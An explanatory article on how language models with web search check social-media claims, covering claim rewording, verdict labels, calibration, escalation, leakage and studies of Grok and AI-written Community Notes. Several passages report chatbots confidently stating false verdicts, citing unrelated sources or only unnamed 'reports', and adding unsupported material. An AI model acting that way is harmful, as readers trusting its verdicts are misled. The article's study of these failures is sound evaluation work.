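# Checking social-media claims with language models and web search: verdicts, confidence and escalation

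## What a language-model fact-checker does

A language-model fact-checker is a computer system that takes a statement from a social-media post, gathers evidence about it and labels it "true", "false" or something in between. It uses a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Grok, the assistant on the social network X. A company makes such a model by running a huge amount of text through a network of adjustable numbers and gradually changing those numbers until the network predicts well which word comes next. The company then trains it further to answer questions and follow instructions. The numbers end up holding a great deal of information about the world, though not in a form anyone can look up, and nothing about events after the training text stops. Web search can supply the missing information. The model writes queries, a search engine returns pages,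 and the model reads them before it answers.

### From post to verdict

Suppose someone writes on X, "Eastmere council has closed half the town's libraries since 2020 and nobody says a word." (The town and the post are invented.) The part about the libraries is a *claim*, a statement about the world that evidence could show to be true or false, and the rest is a complaint. The checker restates the claim so that it makes sense without the rest of the post: "Eastmere council closed at least half of its public libraries between January 2020 and today."

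The model then writes search queries, perhaps "Eastmere library closures" and "Eastmere council library branches 2020". The search returns two useful pages. An old council page lists twelve branches, and a newspaper article from last spring reports that four have shut for good. Four of twelve is a third, so the model gives the *verdict* "false", choosing from a fixed list of labels: true, false, mixed, or not enough evidence. It attaches a *confidence score* of 65%, a number meant to estimate how likely the verdict is to be right.

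The system's operators decided beforehand to accept any verdict with a confidence of 80% or above and to escalate the rest. *Escalation* means passing a claim to a stronger model, a deeper search or a person. Here the stronger model finds council minutes showing that two more branches closed "temporarily" for repairs in 2023 and have not reopened. That makes six of the twelve closed, if a library under repair for years counts. The first verdict now looks doubtful, and the right one depends on what "closed" means, so a person may have to decide.

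In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) asked a search-connected model from Perplexity to judge the central claim of posts on X and return a verdict, a confidence level, a one-sentence reason and up to three sources. Over 600 sampled cases, the model reported high confidence in 415, medium in 114 and low in 71. It had been unable to settle the claim in 70 of the 71 low-confidence cases, so low confidence added little to the verdict and gave almost no help in finding errors among the claims the model did decide.

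### Memory and retrieved pages

The model could have skipped the search and answered from memory. This often works for a much-discussed fact, but for the libraries of a small town the model may produce a plausible and equally fluent answer that isn't based on any information. Most systems therefore retrieve evidence before verifying a claim, according to *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026), which proposes a compromise. Its system answers from memory when the model's verdict is decisive and its reasons are consistent. If the verdict is decisive but the reasons contradict each other, the system searches for the points on which they conflict. If the reasons are consistent but the verdict is hesitant, the model first identifies what information it lacks, and the system then retrieves evidence.

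A language model that bases its verdict on retrieved web pages can check claims about events as recent as yesterday's, and readers can open the pages to check the verdict. *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023) describes an early example. A model with access to Google was given a statement that Donald Trump's driver "did burnouts" at a race. It found reports of a lap in the presidential limousine but nothing about burnouts, and correctly concluded that no evidence supported the statement.

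With web search, the verdict depends on what the search finds and how well the model reads it. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots the same questions before and after publishing its articles on the subject. Once an article was online, Grok and one Gemini model used it to answer correctly that some images of Earth were AI-generated, while two other Gemini models continued to give wrong information. Models can also make mistakes when they have the right source. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard on which the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI added unsupported material to between 6.5% and 19.2% of their summaries of documents they had been given. Summarising is a different task from judging a claim, so those rates do not carry over directly, but they show that a model with the right page will not always stick to it.

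### Replies from @grok

Anyone on X can reply to a post, tag @grok and ask "is this true?" The bot replies publicly in the same thread. Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok in November 2023 and opened it to non-paying X users in December 2024, according to DW's *Fact check* (2025). Perplexity has a similar bot on X. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted more than 1.6 million English-language fact-checking requests to the two bots between February and September 2025.

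DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport that drew over 6.8 million views after Iran's strikes on Israel. The man who posted it insisted it was real, dared readers to ask Grok, and tagged the bot himself, but Grok contradicted him.

*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) classed 17.8% of requests as verification in a sample of 169,137 exchanges with Grok from spring 2025; more people wanted general information. The median reply took 2.68 minutes and drew 44 views, so most answers reached few people besides the one who asked. Wack and Warren found that by early 2026 the median wait for an answer to a verification request had fallen to 59 seconds. Only 30.4% of those answers named a source or gave a link, so most readers could not trace which pages, if any, Grok had read. Another 59.8% referred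 to unnamed reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence.

### AI-written Community Notes

Community Notes, which X launched as Birdwatch in January 2021, relies on volunteers to correct posts. A contributor writes a short note and classifies the post as potentially misleading or not misleading. Other contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful.

A Community Note on X earns a high score when raters who usually disagree both find it helpful, so a majority alone is not enough to publish it. Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that an algorithm infers from each rater's past ratings whom that rater tends to disagree with, and that in practice this pattern closely matches the split between left and right. A note that scores above a set threshold becomes "Currently Rated Helpful" and appears under the post for everyone. Other notes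 end as "Currently Rated Not Helpful" or, far more often, stay at "Needs More Ratings". A note that vouches for a post never appears, however much raters like it, because X's rules and scoring code exclude such notes.

Since September 2025, outside programs have also been able to propose notes. According to X's developer documentation, each note can have at most 280 characters and must include a source link. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run the service at X, describe the admission rules in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). A program's 50 latest trial notes must pass automated checks; for instance, at least 95% must have working links. After that, its daily allowance depends on how raters received its earlier notes. A net success rate (helpful notes minus unhelpful ones, as a share of the total) of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20%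 allows 500.

X's Community Writer is the largest of these programs. It first predicts which posts are likely to earn a helpful note. Two versions of Grok then search the web and X, and each either drafts a note or skips the post. Other models reject weak drafts, one of them by comparing screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited sources. If early ratings are poor, the program deletes the note. In June 2026, it wrote 52% of all notes that reached helpful status.

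People still vote on the notes, rating them for helpfulness rather than truth. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* points out that a note may collect dozens of ratings, most of them favourable, and still stay hidden because the support came from one political side. Many others stay hidden because too few people rated them. For anyone who uses the notes as data, the absence of a note is therefore poor evidence that a post is true.

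### Labelling posts in bulk

Researchers sometimes need verdicts on thousands of posts, more than they can pay people to check. Wack, Warren and Alam (2026), in *The Laziness of the Crowd*, studied 2,250 posts about vaccines for which someone had proposed a Community Note. Posts that survey participants thought hard to check were less likely to get a public note. The researchers suspected that raters were avoiding effort, but the harder claims might also have been true more often, in which case raters were right to hold back. To test this second explanation, they ran every post through OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with web search and sent the low-confidence verdicts to the newer GPT-5. The models did not judge the harder posts significantly more likely to be true (odds ratio 1.08, p = 0.17).

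That is evidence against the rival explanation, to the extent that the verdicts are reliable. But the models were less confident on the harder posts, and this comparison would be distorted if their errors were concentrated there.

*MASH* (2025), a dataset of posts about hurricanes, relies on the same kind of labelling. Gemini with Google Search marked about 18% of the TikTok and YouTube posts as false information, compared with 7% on Reddit. Limits on the search service allowed only one pass. Readers see verdicts like these only as percentages, which include the model's errors.

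### Measuring agreement

Evaluators judge a checker's verdicts by comparing them with *reference labels*, usually the verdicts of human fact-checkers on the same claims. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a typical set-up in which 15 models had to predict the ratings that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had given to more than 6,000 claims on its six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire".

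Four measures of agreement recur in this work. *Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that match the reference label, so 80 matches on 100 claims give 80%. It can be misleading when one label is much more common than the others. If 90 of the 100 claims are true, a program that labels every claim "true" scores 90% but misses all 10 false claims.

*Macro F1* gives a low score to the program that always answers "true". Each label gets an F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of two shares, the share of the model's uses of the label that were right and the share of claims deserving the label that received it. F1 is low if either share is low, and macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over the labels. The program gets an F1 of 0.95 for "true" and 0 for "false", so its macro F1 is 0.47.

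*Cohen's kappa* corrects the agreement between two labellers for what chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Wack and Warren had two people sort 100 of Grok's replies into true, false, mixed and declined. The two agreed on 84% of the replies. Given how often each person used each category, chance would have produced about 34% agreement. That gives a kappa of 0.76, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

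*Krippendorff's alpha* uses the same idea but is based on disagreement. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of labellers, even when some skip claims, and can count "true" against "mostly true" as a smaller disagreement than "true" against "false". If three fact-checkers' labels differ half as much as expected by chance, their alpha is 0.5.

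None of the four directly measures truth. Two models that make the same mistake will still agree, as Wack and Warren caution about their own comparison of Grok with Perplexity.

### Whether the verdict is right, and whether the score warns when it is wrong

When a fact-checker is 80% accurate, one verdict in five is wrong, and the accuracy figure does not show which. The wording of an answer is a poor guide to whether it is correct. In *Who gets Grokked the most?*, Mantzarlis (2026) lists breaking news events about which Grok confidently spread misinformation, including the Bondi Beach attack and US strikes on Iran, but acknowledges that Grok's assessments may be more right than wrong at scale.

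A fact-checker's confidence scores need a test of their own. Part of that test is *calibration*, or how closely confidence matches accuracy. If the scores are well calibrated, 80% of the verdicts given 80% confidence will be right. Earlier research found that language models are imperfectly calibrated, so *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) argues for evaluating confidence alongside accuracy.

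Two hypothetical checkers each judge 100 claims and get 80 right. The first gives every verdict 95% confidence. The second gives 95% confidence to 70 verdicts, of which 67 are right, and 45% to the other 30, of which 13 are right. Under the rule from the Eastmere example, which escalates anything below 80%, the first checker escalates nothing, so all 20 of its errors are published. The second escalates 30 claims, which include 17 of its 20 errors.

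Calibration alone would not have produced that result. If the first checker had given every verdict 80% confidence, its scores would have matched its accuracy exactly, but the rule would still have let every error through. The scores also have to be lower for wrong verdicts than for right ones, a property called *discrimination*. A well-calibrated checker can still be inaccurate. One that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it is no more accurate than a coin flip on a true-or-false question.

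## Stating the claim and choosing the verdict labels

Before a checker can search for evidence, someone has to decide which statement in the post to judge and which verdict labels to allow. Either decision can change the verdict even if the evidence stays the same.

### Turning a post into a claim

The first job is to restate the post so that it can be checked on its own, which researchers call *claim normalisation*. It was one of the tasks at CheckThat! 2025, a competition for fact-checking software. *AKCIT-FN at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), a paper by one of the competing teams, describes the aim as keeping all the factual content and removing opinions, repetition and irrelevant material. One sample post repeats "I guess the left is okay with this" three times before it reaches its subject. Claim normalisation resembles summarising, but a summary that leaves out critical facts or adds invented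 ones leads the checker to the wrong claim, and *Reasoning-Guided Claim Normalization for Noisy Multilingual Social Media Posts* (2025) warns that ordinary summaries may do either.

*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) gives detailed instructions for wording claims. Annotators built its dataset of 4,568 claims from fact-checking articles. They replaced a pronoun with a name if a reader could not tell whom it meant, so a Nigerian presidential candidate's "We have 21 million unemployed young men and women" became a claim about Nigeria. They turned questions into statements. They also deleted "says" in front of a reported claim, unless the point was to find out whether the person had said it. When in doubt, they left the wording alone.

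On X, "this" or "he" may refer to a quoted post, a picture or an earlier message in the thread, so the program needs to see those too. Claimify, the system described in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), uses a language model to look for unclear references and sentences whose grammar allows several readings. If the context settles the meaning, the model rewrites the sentence. Otherwise it drops the whole sentence, even if part of it was clear and checkable. *UNH at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) applies the same rule to social-media posts. The rule keeps the checker from judging something the post's author never meant, but the dropped claims disappear from any statistics.

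Many posts make several claims at once. AVeriTeC's annotators split a sentence about productivity rising in both Scotland and Wales into two claims, each of which had to make sense alone. Sentences that claim a cause are harder to split. The instructions give the invented example "Alice has never lost an election because she always supports cheese subsidies", for which annotators had to judge whether her support for the subsidies caused her victories. PolitiFact doesn't split compound statements and gives each one a single overall rating. A checker that takes this approach needs a label like "mixed" for a sentence with one true half and one false half.

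Opinions can be hard to separate from factual claims. "Cannabis should be legalised" is an opinion, but "legalising cannabis has reduced opioid deaths" is a factual claim. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 sort 61,514 claims by whether their wording presented them as fact or as personal belief. It classed 60% as opinions, including a prediction that Bernie Sanders' health plan would let Republican governors take away Medicaid. Fact-checking organisations had already given all of these claims a verdict, so a filter based on tone would have discarded many checkable claims. All five models in the study were more accurate on the opinion-like claims (GPT-4o scored 79% on them and 65% on the rest). Saju and colleagues suspect that the models rely more on tone and plausibility than on knowledge of the facts.

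Joke requests are also a problem, and their wording rarely identifies them, because almost everyone asks "is this true?" Wack and Warren had a model read each request alongside the post above it, and the model classified 24.4% of requests as rhetorical or as containing no question.

A claim also needs a date. "Israel already had 50% of its population vaccinated" was false at the start of the Covid-19 vaccination campaign and true later. AVeriTeC's annotators recorded when the speaker made each claim, and PolitiFact judges a statement on the information available when it was made. The fact-checking platform Lenz, in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), uses the date a user submitted the claim, which may be well after the original post. The choice of date can matter. Of the 171 Community Notes that Wack and Warren examined on posts Grok had judged true, ten objected only that later events had made the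 post out of date.

Attached images are harder to handle, because the text may mean little without them. Schlichtkrull and colleagues had annotators transcribe any words in an image, but discarded claims that depended on more than text. Saju and colleagues removed 5,204 claims for the same reason. Wack and Warren told their model when a post had an image or video attached, but did not show the model the attachment. Given a photo of a boarded-up door captioned "Eastmere library this morning", these studies would either discard the claim or give the model the caption without the photo.

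### What rewording can lose

Tidying a claim's wording may settle the point in dispute before anyone has searched. The Eastmere verdict depended on whether the two libraries under repair counted as closed. The claim becomes false if the program rewrites "closed" as "permanently closed", but true if it writes "no longer open to the public".

Similarly, when a claim was too vague to check, AVeriTeC's annotators could replace it with a more specific version that the fact-checking article had tested. A complaint that Amazon was hurting American towns, cities and states might become a claim that Amazon was costing them state tax revenue. The specific claim is easier to check, but a town could lose tax revenue and still gain from Amazon overall.

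Lenz removes emotive and ambiguous language before any model sees the claim. The five models in its study judged identical text, so differences in wording cannot explain their disagreements. But people who consult a chatbot usually give it the original post, and Lenz acknowledges that its results may not represent what they would get. Wack and Warren kept the original post and had the model find the central claim. Their output format includes a one-sentence reason for the verdict but not the claim the model picked, so two models that seem to disagree may have judged different statements. Storing the original post next to an explicit restatement would let a reader catch both problems.

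### From two labels to six

A checker limited to "true" and "false" has no good label for a half-truth or for a claim on which it found no evidence. PolitiFact accommodates half-truths by rating statements True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False or Pants on Fire, the last for false claims that are also ridiculous. Its founder concedes in Reporters' Lab's *PolitiFact at 15* (2022) that reducing a complex article to "Half True" is subjective, but considers it a service to readers who won't read a thousand words.

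None of the six grades means that the evidence is missing. AVeriTeC has a label for that:

| AVeriTeC label | When it applies | Share of test claims |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The evidence backs the claim | 25.5% |
| Refuted | The evidence contradicts the claim | 62.0% |
| Not enough evidence | The evidence leaves all or part of the claim open | 6.2% |
| Conflicting evidence/cherry-picking | Sources disagree, or the claim misleads by leaving out context | 6.3% |

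Many fact-checkers call a claim false when they find nothing to support it. Schlichtkrull and colleagues told their annotators to use "not enough evidence" instead, unless the claim was very unlikely. Finding no record is evidence only if a search would probably have turned one up. For example, nobody could find a nationwide curfew in Kenya between independence and Covid-19, but records of one might never have reached the internet, so the claim that the Covid curfew was the first was labelled "not enough evidence". Nobody could find a link between Shakira and Canada either, but so much information about her is available that the annotators could refute "Shakira is Canadian".

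The label "Conflicting evidence/cherry-picking" covers both claims on which reliable sources contradict each other and claims that are accurate but misleading, such as "Alice has never lost an election" when she has only run unopposed. The models of 2023 could hardly use this label. GPT-3.5, given no evidence, had an F1 score of 0.02 on it, compared with 0.71 on "refuted".

People find the four labels difficult as well. When a second set of annotators gathered evidence again for 100 of the claims, their labels agreed with the first set's with a kappa of 0.619. This version of kappa assumes that chance alone would produce agreement on one claim in four, so the labels matched on about 71% of the claims. The wording of the claims was already fixed, so differences in wording caused none of the mismatches.

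Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*, measured how much the number of labels matters. They took 17,856 claims that PolitiFact had rated between 2007 and January 2024 and merged Pants on Fire into False, which left five labels. For a three-label version, they merged True with Mostly True and False with Mostly False. For a two-label version, they also counted Half True as true. They tested several of Meta's Llama 3 models with and without web search results, from which they excluded well-known fact-checking sites so that the models could not simply copy the answer. The accuracy of the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, was:

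| Labels | Random guessing | Without search results | With search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 21.3% | 35.7% | 40.5% |
| Three | 37.1% | 55.6% | 58.9% |
| Two | 50.1% | 70.7% | 73.4% |

Part of the rise from 40.5% to 73.4% is luck, because guessing is easier with fewer labels. But the model also covered more of the distance between random guessing and a perfect score, 47% with two labels compared with 24% with five. This suggests that many of its mistakes with five labels were between neighbouring labels. The number of labels made no measurable difference to the quality of its written explanations.

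Llama 3.3's training data ended in December 2023, and current models are much stronger, so the pattern is more useful than the percentages. Sahitaj and colleagues also left out claims from social-media posts that didn't come from a public figure, because PolitiFact had rated most of them false, so a checker of ordinary posts would face a different mix of verdicts.

### Where half-truths go

Suppose PolitiFact had rated the Eastmere post Half True. Checker A calls it Mostly False and checker B calls it Mostly True, so each is one grade away. Their scores depend on the labels in use:

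| Labels in use | A: Mostly False | B: Mostly True |
|---|---|---|
| Five grades | wrong | wrong |
| Three, with Half True separate | wrong | wrong |
| Two, with Half True counted as true | wrong | right |
| Two, with Half True counted as false | right | wrong |

Studies that use two labels differ on how to classify Half True. Sahitaj and colleagues count it as true, while Saju and colleagues translate it as "partly false/misleading" and count it as false. This choice determines the reference label for the 19.8% of the 17,856 claims that were rated Half True.

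Bayiz, Amini and Topcu (2026), in *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection*, tested how moving the cut between misinformation and other claims affects models' agreement with PolitiFact. They numbered PolitiFact's grades from 0 for Pants on Fire to 5 for True and sampled 1,165 claims, about 200 from each grade. Researchers customarily treat grades below 3 as misinformation, which covered 600 of the claims. Raising the cut to 4 adds Half True, for a total of 800. Bayiz and colleagues compared seven set-ups built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o models, using the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of agreement between two yes-or-no labels that is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for guessing. All seven matched PolitiFact best with the cut at 4. The models apparently treated half-truths more like falsehoods than truths, which the customary cut counts as an error.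 Anyone who reports a true-or-false score should say how half-truths were counted, and preferably give the score both ways.

### Two prompts side by side

The instructions that Wack and Warren gave Perplexity's model and those that Lenz gave five leading models in 2026 handle these problems very differently:

| | Wack and Warren | *Beyond Benchmarks* |
|---|---|---|
| What the model reads | The original post, its date and author, and a note of any image or video | A reworded claim and the date a user submitted it |
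| Main question | Is the central claim true? Yes, no or cannot determine | Which of five labels fits? True, Mostly True, Mixed, Mostly False or False |
| Minor errors | Ignore them if the main assertion holds | Mostly True |
| Misleading framing | "Mixed", in a separate and stricter verdict | No specific rule |
| No adequate evidence | Cannot determine | Choose a label anyway and report low confidence |
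| Confidence | High, medium or low | 1 to 10 |
| Order of the answer | Labels, then a one-sentence reason | Two to four sentences of reasoning, then the label |

Wack and Warren's version avoids much of the difficulty with half-truths by asking for two verdicts. A post with accurate figures and a misleading slant can receive "yes" for its central claim and "mixed" for the stricter verdict, and the researcher can decide later which to count. The instructions forbid the model to let the stricter verdict affect its answer on the central claim. Of 200 posts on which Grok had given a mixed answer, the model found the central claim accurate in 100 and inaccurate in 67, so asking directly about the central claim often produces a clear verdict when a looser question does not.

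The weakness is that the model must decide what is central. The instructions allow "rounded figures", but if Eastmere had closed five of its twelve libraries, two careful people could disagree about whether "half" was a rounded figure or a false claim. On Lenz's scale, the same case would be Mostly True or Mixed, which records the doubt but not its cause.

The order of the label and the reasoning may matter too. A language model writes one word after another, so reasoning written after the label can justify it but can't influence it. The order should matter less for models that reason at length before they start to answer, as Lenz's did.

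Lenz has already changed its labels once. Its May 2026 study used True, Mostly True, Misleading and False, but the July version replaced Misleading with Mixed and Mostly False. Lenz warns that figures from the two versions cannot be compared as a result.

### Whether to let the model abstain

*Abstention* means declining to give a verdict of true or false. Lenz ruled it out because some models abstain much more readily than others, and the aim was to compare their verdicts on the claims, not how readily they abstain. Lenz also argues that a refusal doesn't help someone who wants a claim checked, and that a low confidence score can indicate doubt instead.

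Those reasons are good for a study of disagreement but weaker for a system that publishes its verdicts. One of Lenz's claims was that an obscure album is available only as MP3s and that no lossless copy exists. The five models gave it five different labels. None of the labels means "the evidence doesn't settle this", and a confidence score can make up for the missing label only if the score is reliable.

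Letting a system abstain lowers its *coverage*, the share of claims on which it gives a verdict. Saju and colleagues asked five models from 2023 and 2024, without web search, to label claims in 30 languages "true", "false" or "no verdict". They measured accuracy only on the claims a model answered. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 73.3%, but declined to judge 43% of the claims, so it was right on about 42% of all claims and wrong on 15%. The older GPT-3.5 was less accurate, at 69.4%, but declined only 16.6%, so it was right on 58% of all claims and wrong on 25%.

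A platform that labels people's posts might prefer GPT-4o because it made far fewer errors. A researcher estimating how many posts are false might not, because the missing 43% could differ from the rest. Search probably reduces this problem. Perplexity's model left only 73 of Wack and Warren's 600 cases unresolved, although those were different claims and a different model.

It also matters which claims a model declines. The "no verdict" label was useful if GPT-4o mostly declined claims it would have got wrong, but less so if it declined more or less at random and withheld correct verdicts. The published figures don't show which happened, because they include no answers from GPT-4o on the claims it declined. Researchers can find out by asking the model for the likelier label on every claim and, in a separate field, whether the evidence is good enough to publish that label.

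## Searching the web and weighing the evidence

A checker should give a verdict or abstain depending on the evidence it has found. Many systems search in a loop, deciding after each round whether to search again or give a verdict.

### The search loop in ClaimCheck

Putta, Devasier and Li (2025), in *ClaimCheck*, describe a system of the same name that runs the loop on Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion adjustable numbers. That is small enough for a consumer graphics card, on which a claim takes about 79 seconds. The model carries out every step except the search itself, with different instructions each time:

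1. It considers the different parts of the claim and writes a set of search queries.
2. Google returns a list of pages for each query. The public demonstration keeps only the top three.
3. The model summarises what each page adds and discards pages that don't help.
4. It combines the summaries into one analysis, noting where sources agree or conflict (a conflict can be a sign that the claim is ambiguous). If it finds a gap, it writes another query and returns to step 2.
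5. It chooses a verdict on the basis of the analysis and explains it.

In step 4 of checking the Eastmere claim, the model could detect that the newspaper had counted only permanent closures, and then search for branches that had shut for repairs. Step 3 is riskier because the later steps work from its summaries. If a summary shortens "closed temporarily in 2023" to "closed in 2023", the later steps will not show that there was any doubt.

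ClaimCheck's verdicts matched the reference label on 76.4% of the 500 claims in AVeriTeC's development set, which researchers use to try out their systems. Without evidence, Qwen3-4B scored 52.0%, worse than the 61.0% from calling every claim "refuted", so the model's memory was of little use on its own. Some of ClaimCheck's mismatches may not be errors, since AVeriTeC's human annotators often disagreed too.

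Putta and colleagues also switched off the model's reasoning (the working it writes out before answering) at one step at a time. On a sample of 100 claims, accuracy fell from 75% to 65% without reasoning at the verdict step, 66% at the summarising step, 71% at query writing and 72% at the combined analysis. A model eight times larger scored 76% on the same sample. Differences of a few claims in 100 could be chance, but the two largest drops suggest that reading the evidence carefully matters more than writing clever queries.

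### When to stop searching

ClaimCheck always searches at least once. Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *FIRE*, let the model skip the search if it is already confident. At each turn, their system takes the claim *c*, the evidence so far *E* and the model's own knowledge *k*, and applies one rule:

f(c, E, k) = a verdict, if the model is confident; a new search query, if it is not

*E* starts empty, so the model makes its first decision from memory alone. Each search adds its results to *E*, and the model tries again. Searching more for harder claims is a mild form of escalation. After a fixed maximum number of searches, the model has to answer "true" or "false" using whatever evidence it has.

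FIRE cut the cost of running the model by an average factor of 7.6 and the cost of searching by a factor of 16.5 compared with earlier systems, with slightly better results. But most of the test claims came from chatbots' answers to general questions, and a model can often judge such claims from what it learned in training. Posts about the day's news would need more searches, so the savings would probably be smaller.

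Xie and colleagues found two problems with the rule. The model kept sending near-identical queries, even when told to look for something new. Stopping after two similar queries in a row cut the search cost for 631 claims from $0.44 to $0.29 and hardly changed the accuracy. More seriously, the models were sometimes confident without good reason, and under this rule that confidence ends the search. Xie and colleagues tried requiring at least one or two searches before any verdict, which exposes the model to evidence that could contradict its first guess.

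FIRE also has no label for missing evidence. A claim that is still unresolved when the searches run out gets the same kind of verdict as one the model settled immediately. A system that limits searches should at least record which claims reached the limit.

### How much search helped 15 models

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) reported the comparison mentioned earlier, of 15 models with PolitiFact's ratings, in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. They tested models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, some with web search, on 6,137 claims from 2007 to 2024. The models could give one of PolitiFact's six grades or answer "not enough information".

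Without web search, the standard models' macro F1 was only about 0.1 to 0.3. Reasoning at length before answering raised scores by about 0.06 in the models it helped, but lowered one Gemini model's score by 0.03. DeVerna and colleagues describe the gains from web search as moderate, but the effect varied widely between models. Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and the smaller GPT-4o mini's by 0.35. The two Gemini models with search scored lower than their versions without it, and they almost never cited a page.

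The researchers then built a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles and gave the models the three, six or nine summaries that best matched each claim. Macro F1 rose by an average of 233%. According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, it rose from 0.27 to 0.90 in the best case.

Most of that rise comes from finding an existing fact-check. The database included PolitiFact's articles on the claims in the test, and every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The right summary was among the top three 96% of the time and among the top six 98%. A model could score well by recognising the matching summary and copying its verdict, but that wouldn't work for a claim that hasn't been fact-checked.

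DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by their reasoning. The experiment can't establish that, because the database included the fact-check article for each claim, which gave the answer. A better test would have removed that article before asking about the claim. The result is still useful for catching old falsehoods when they resurface, since it shows that even cheap models can match a claim to an existing fact-check.

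Part of the gain from web search probably has the same explanation. With search, 46% of GPT-4o's answers, or 72% of those that included any link, linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim being checked.

### Answers that leak into the test

Researchers call this problem *leakage*, where the checker sees information that did not exist when the claim was new. Putta and colleagues tried to prevent it by restricting ClaimCheck to pages published before the claim's date. They couldn't restrict GPT-4o with OpenAI's search tool in the same way. GPT-4o with search scored 74.6% on AVeriTeC, but it often retrieved the fact-checks from which the dataset took its labels.

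Date limits are hard to enforce, however. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's date filter on 393 forecasting questions whose answers had since become known, limiting each search to pages from before the question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major later information, and for 41%, at least one revealed the answer. DuckDuckGo's filter did worse, at 81% and 55%. The pages included a missile database that first appeared in 2017 but had updates up to 2023, and a 2016 article displayed beside a link to news of a missile launch in December 2023. Forecasting questions differ from disputed claims, but date-filtered searches for either can return later information, so ClaimCheck's 76.4% may include some leaked answers.

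Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, measured how evidence published after a claim affects fact-checking accuracy. They took the AVeriTeC claims labelled supported or refuted, removed evidence from fact-checking sites, and worked out when the remaining pages had appeared. A model was right 78.2% of the time when it saw only pages from before the claim, and 84.4% of the time when later pages were included. About half of the difference (3.1 points) was strictly due to hindsight. The rest arose because the date rule also excluded pages with no reliable date, which left the model with less to read. On a second dataset, where few pages were newer than the claims, later evidence made almost no difference.

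Leakage can also come from the model's memory, since its training text may include the outcome. Lu and Setiawan tested a model on claims without giving it any evidence, then replaced the names in the claims with placeholders. Accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%, but the share of true claims labelled true fell from 42% to 13%. The model now labelled almost every claim false, which still gives fairly high accuracy on a dataset where most claims are false. For the true claim that Russia had developed a new Covid-19 vaccine, its verdict changed from certainly true to certainly false when placeholders hid "Russia" and "COVID-19". Nobody could judge that claim without the names, so the drop overstates how much the model had relied on remembered outcomes. A control model whose training ended before the events showed the opposite pattern, which points to memory as part of the cause.

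Testing on newer claims only partly solves this. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) tests six models on fact-checks from the last quarter of 2025, after the models' training had ended. Some of the claims were about historical events or long-standing policies, so the models could judge them from what they had learned in training.

Outside a test, a checker that finds a good fact-check should use it. But a test score earned that way can mislead people about how well the checker handles claims that nobody has checked. Evaluators could avoid this by reporting accuracy separately for claims with and without an existing fact-check.

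### Claims that nobody has checked yet

During breaking news, there may be no reliable page to find. DeVerna and colleagues did not test this situation, but Full Fact did in its 2026 before-and-after trial, which used neutrally worded questions. In the first five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors by Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models. For example, most of the models identified an AI-generated picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair plane as real. Every model that made this mistake gave the correct answer once Full Fact's article was online.

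Full Fact counted errors but did not say how many questions it had asked, so the trial gives no error rate. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and that Full Fact had reached them through a service for developers. When Google tried the same claims on the Gemini website, it found that Gemini "consistently debunked" them. But Google ran its test after Full Fact contacted it about the errors, by which time fact-checks were available for Gemini to find. OpenAI also objected to the use of a developer service, and pointed out that the prompts had contained links to posts instead of the images or videos themselves.

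Timing affects all tests of this kind. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests chatbots on false claims during the month they are spreading. According to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, repeating an audit weeks later will probably produce different answers, because chatbots cite new debunkings as they appear.

*Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* analyses 2,268 responses from four leading models to 63 fabrications from state-backed influence campaigns. The models rejected the fabrication 93% of the time if at least one certified fact-checking organisation had debunked it, but only 76% of the time if none had. They rarely repeated the falsehood outright (3% of all responses) and more often left the user unable to tell whether it was true (16%). Fact-checkers may choose stories that are better known or easier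 to disprove, so the fact-checks themselves may not account for the whole gap. But the models tended to echo the wording of corrections available during their training, which suggests that fact-checks can help even without a search.

### Wrong matches and planted pages

Sometimes a search finds a real source that is unrelated to the claim. Full Fact found that Grok treated an unrelated lease notice from Manchester City Council as evidence that preparations for a government office had begun before an election. Grok also mistook a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station for one of an Iranian missile strike on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT said the same video showed a fire in Tel Aviv in October 2024, gave a street name and cited an Israeli news outlet as the source. Such details make an answer look well researched, but a reader can discover the mistake only by opening the source and comparing it with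 the post.

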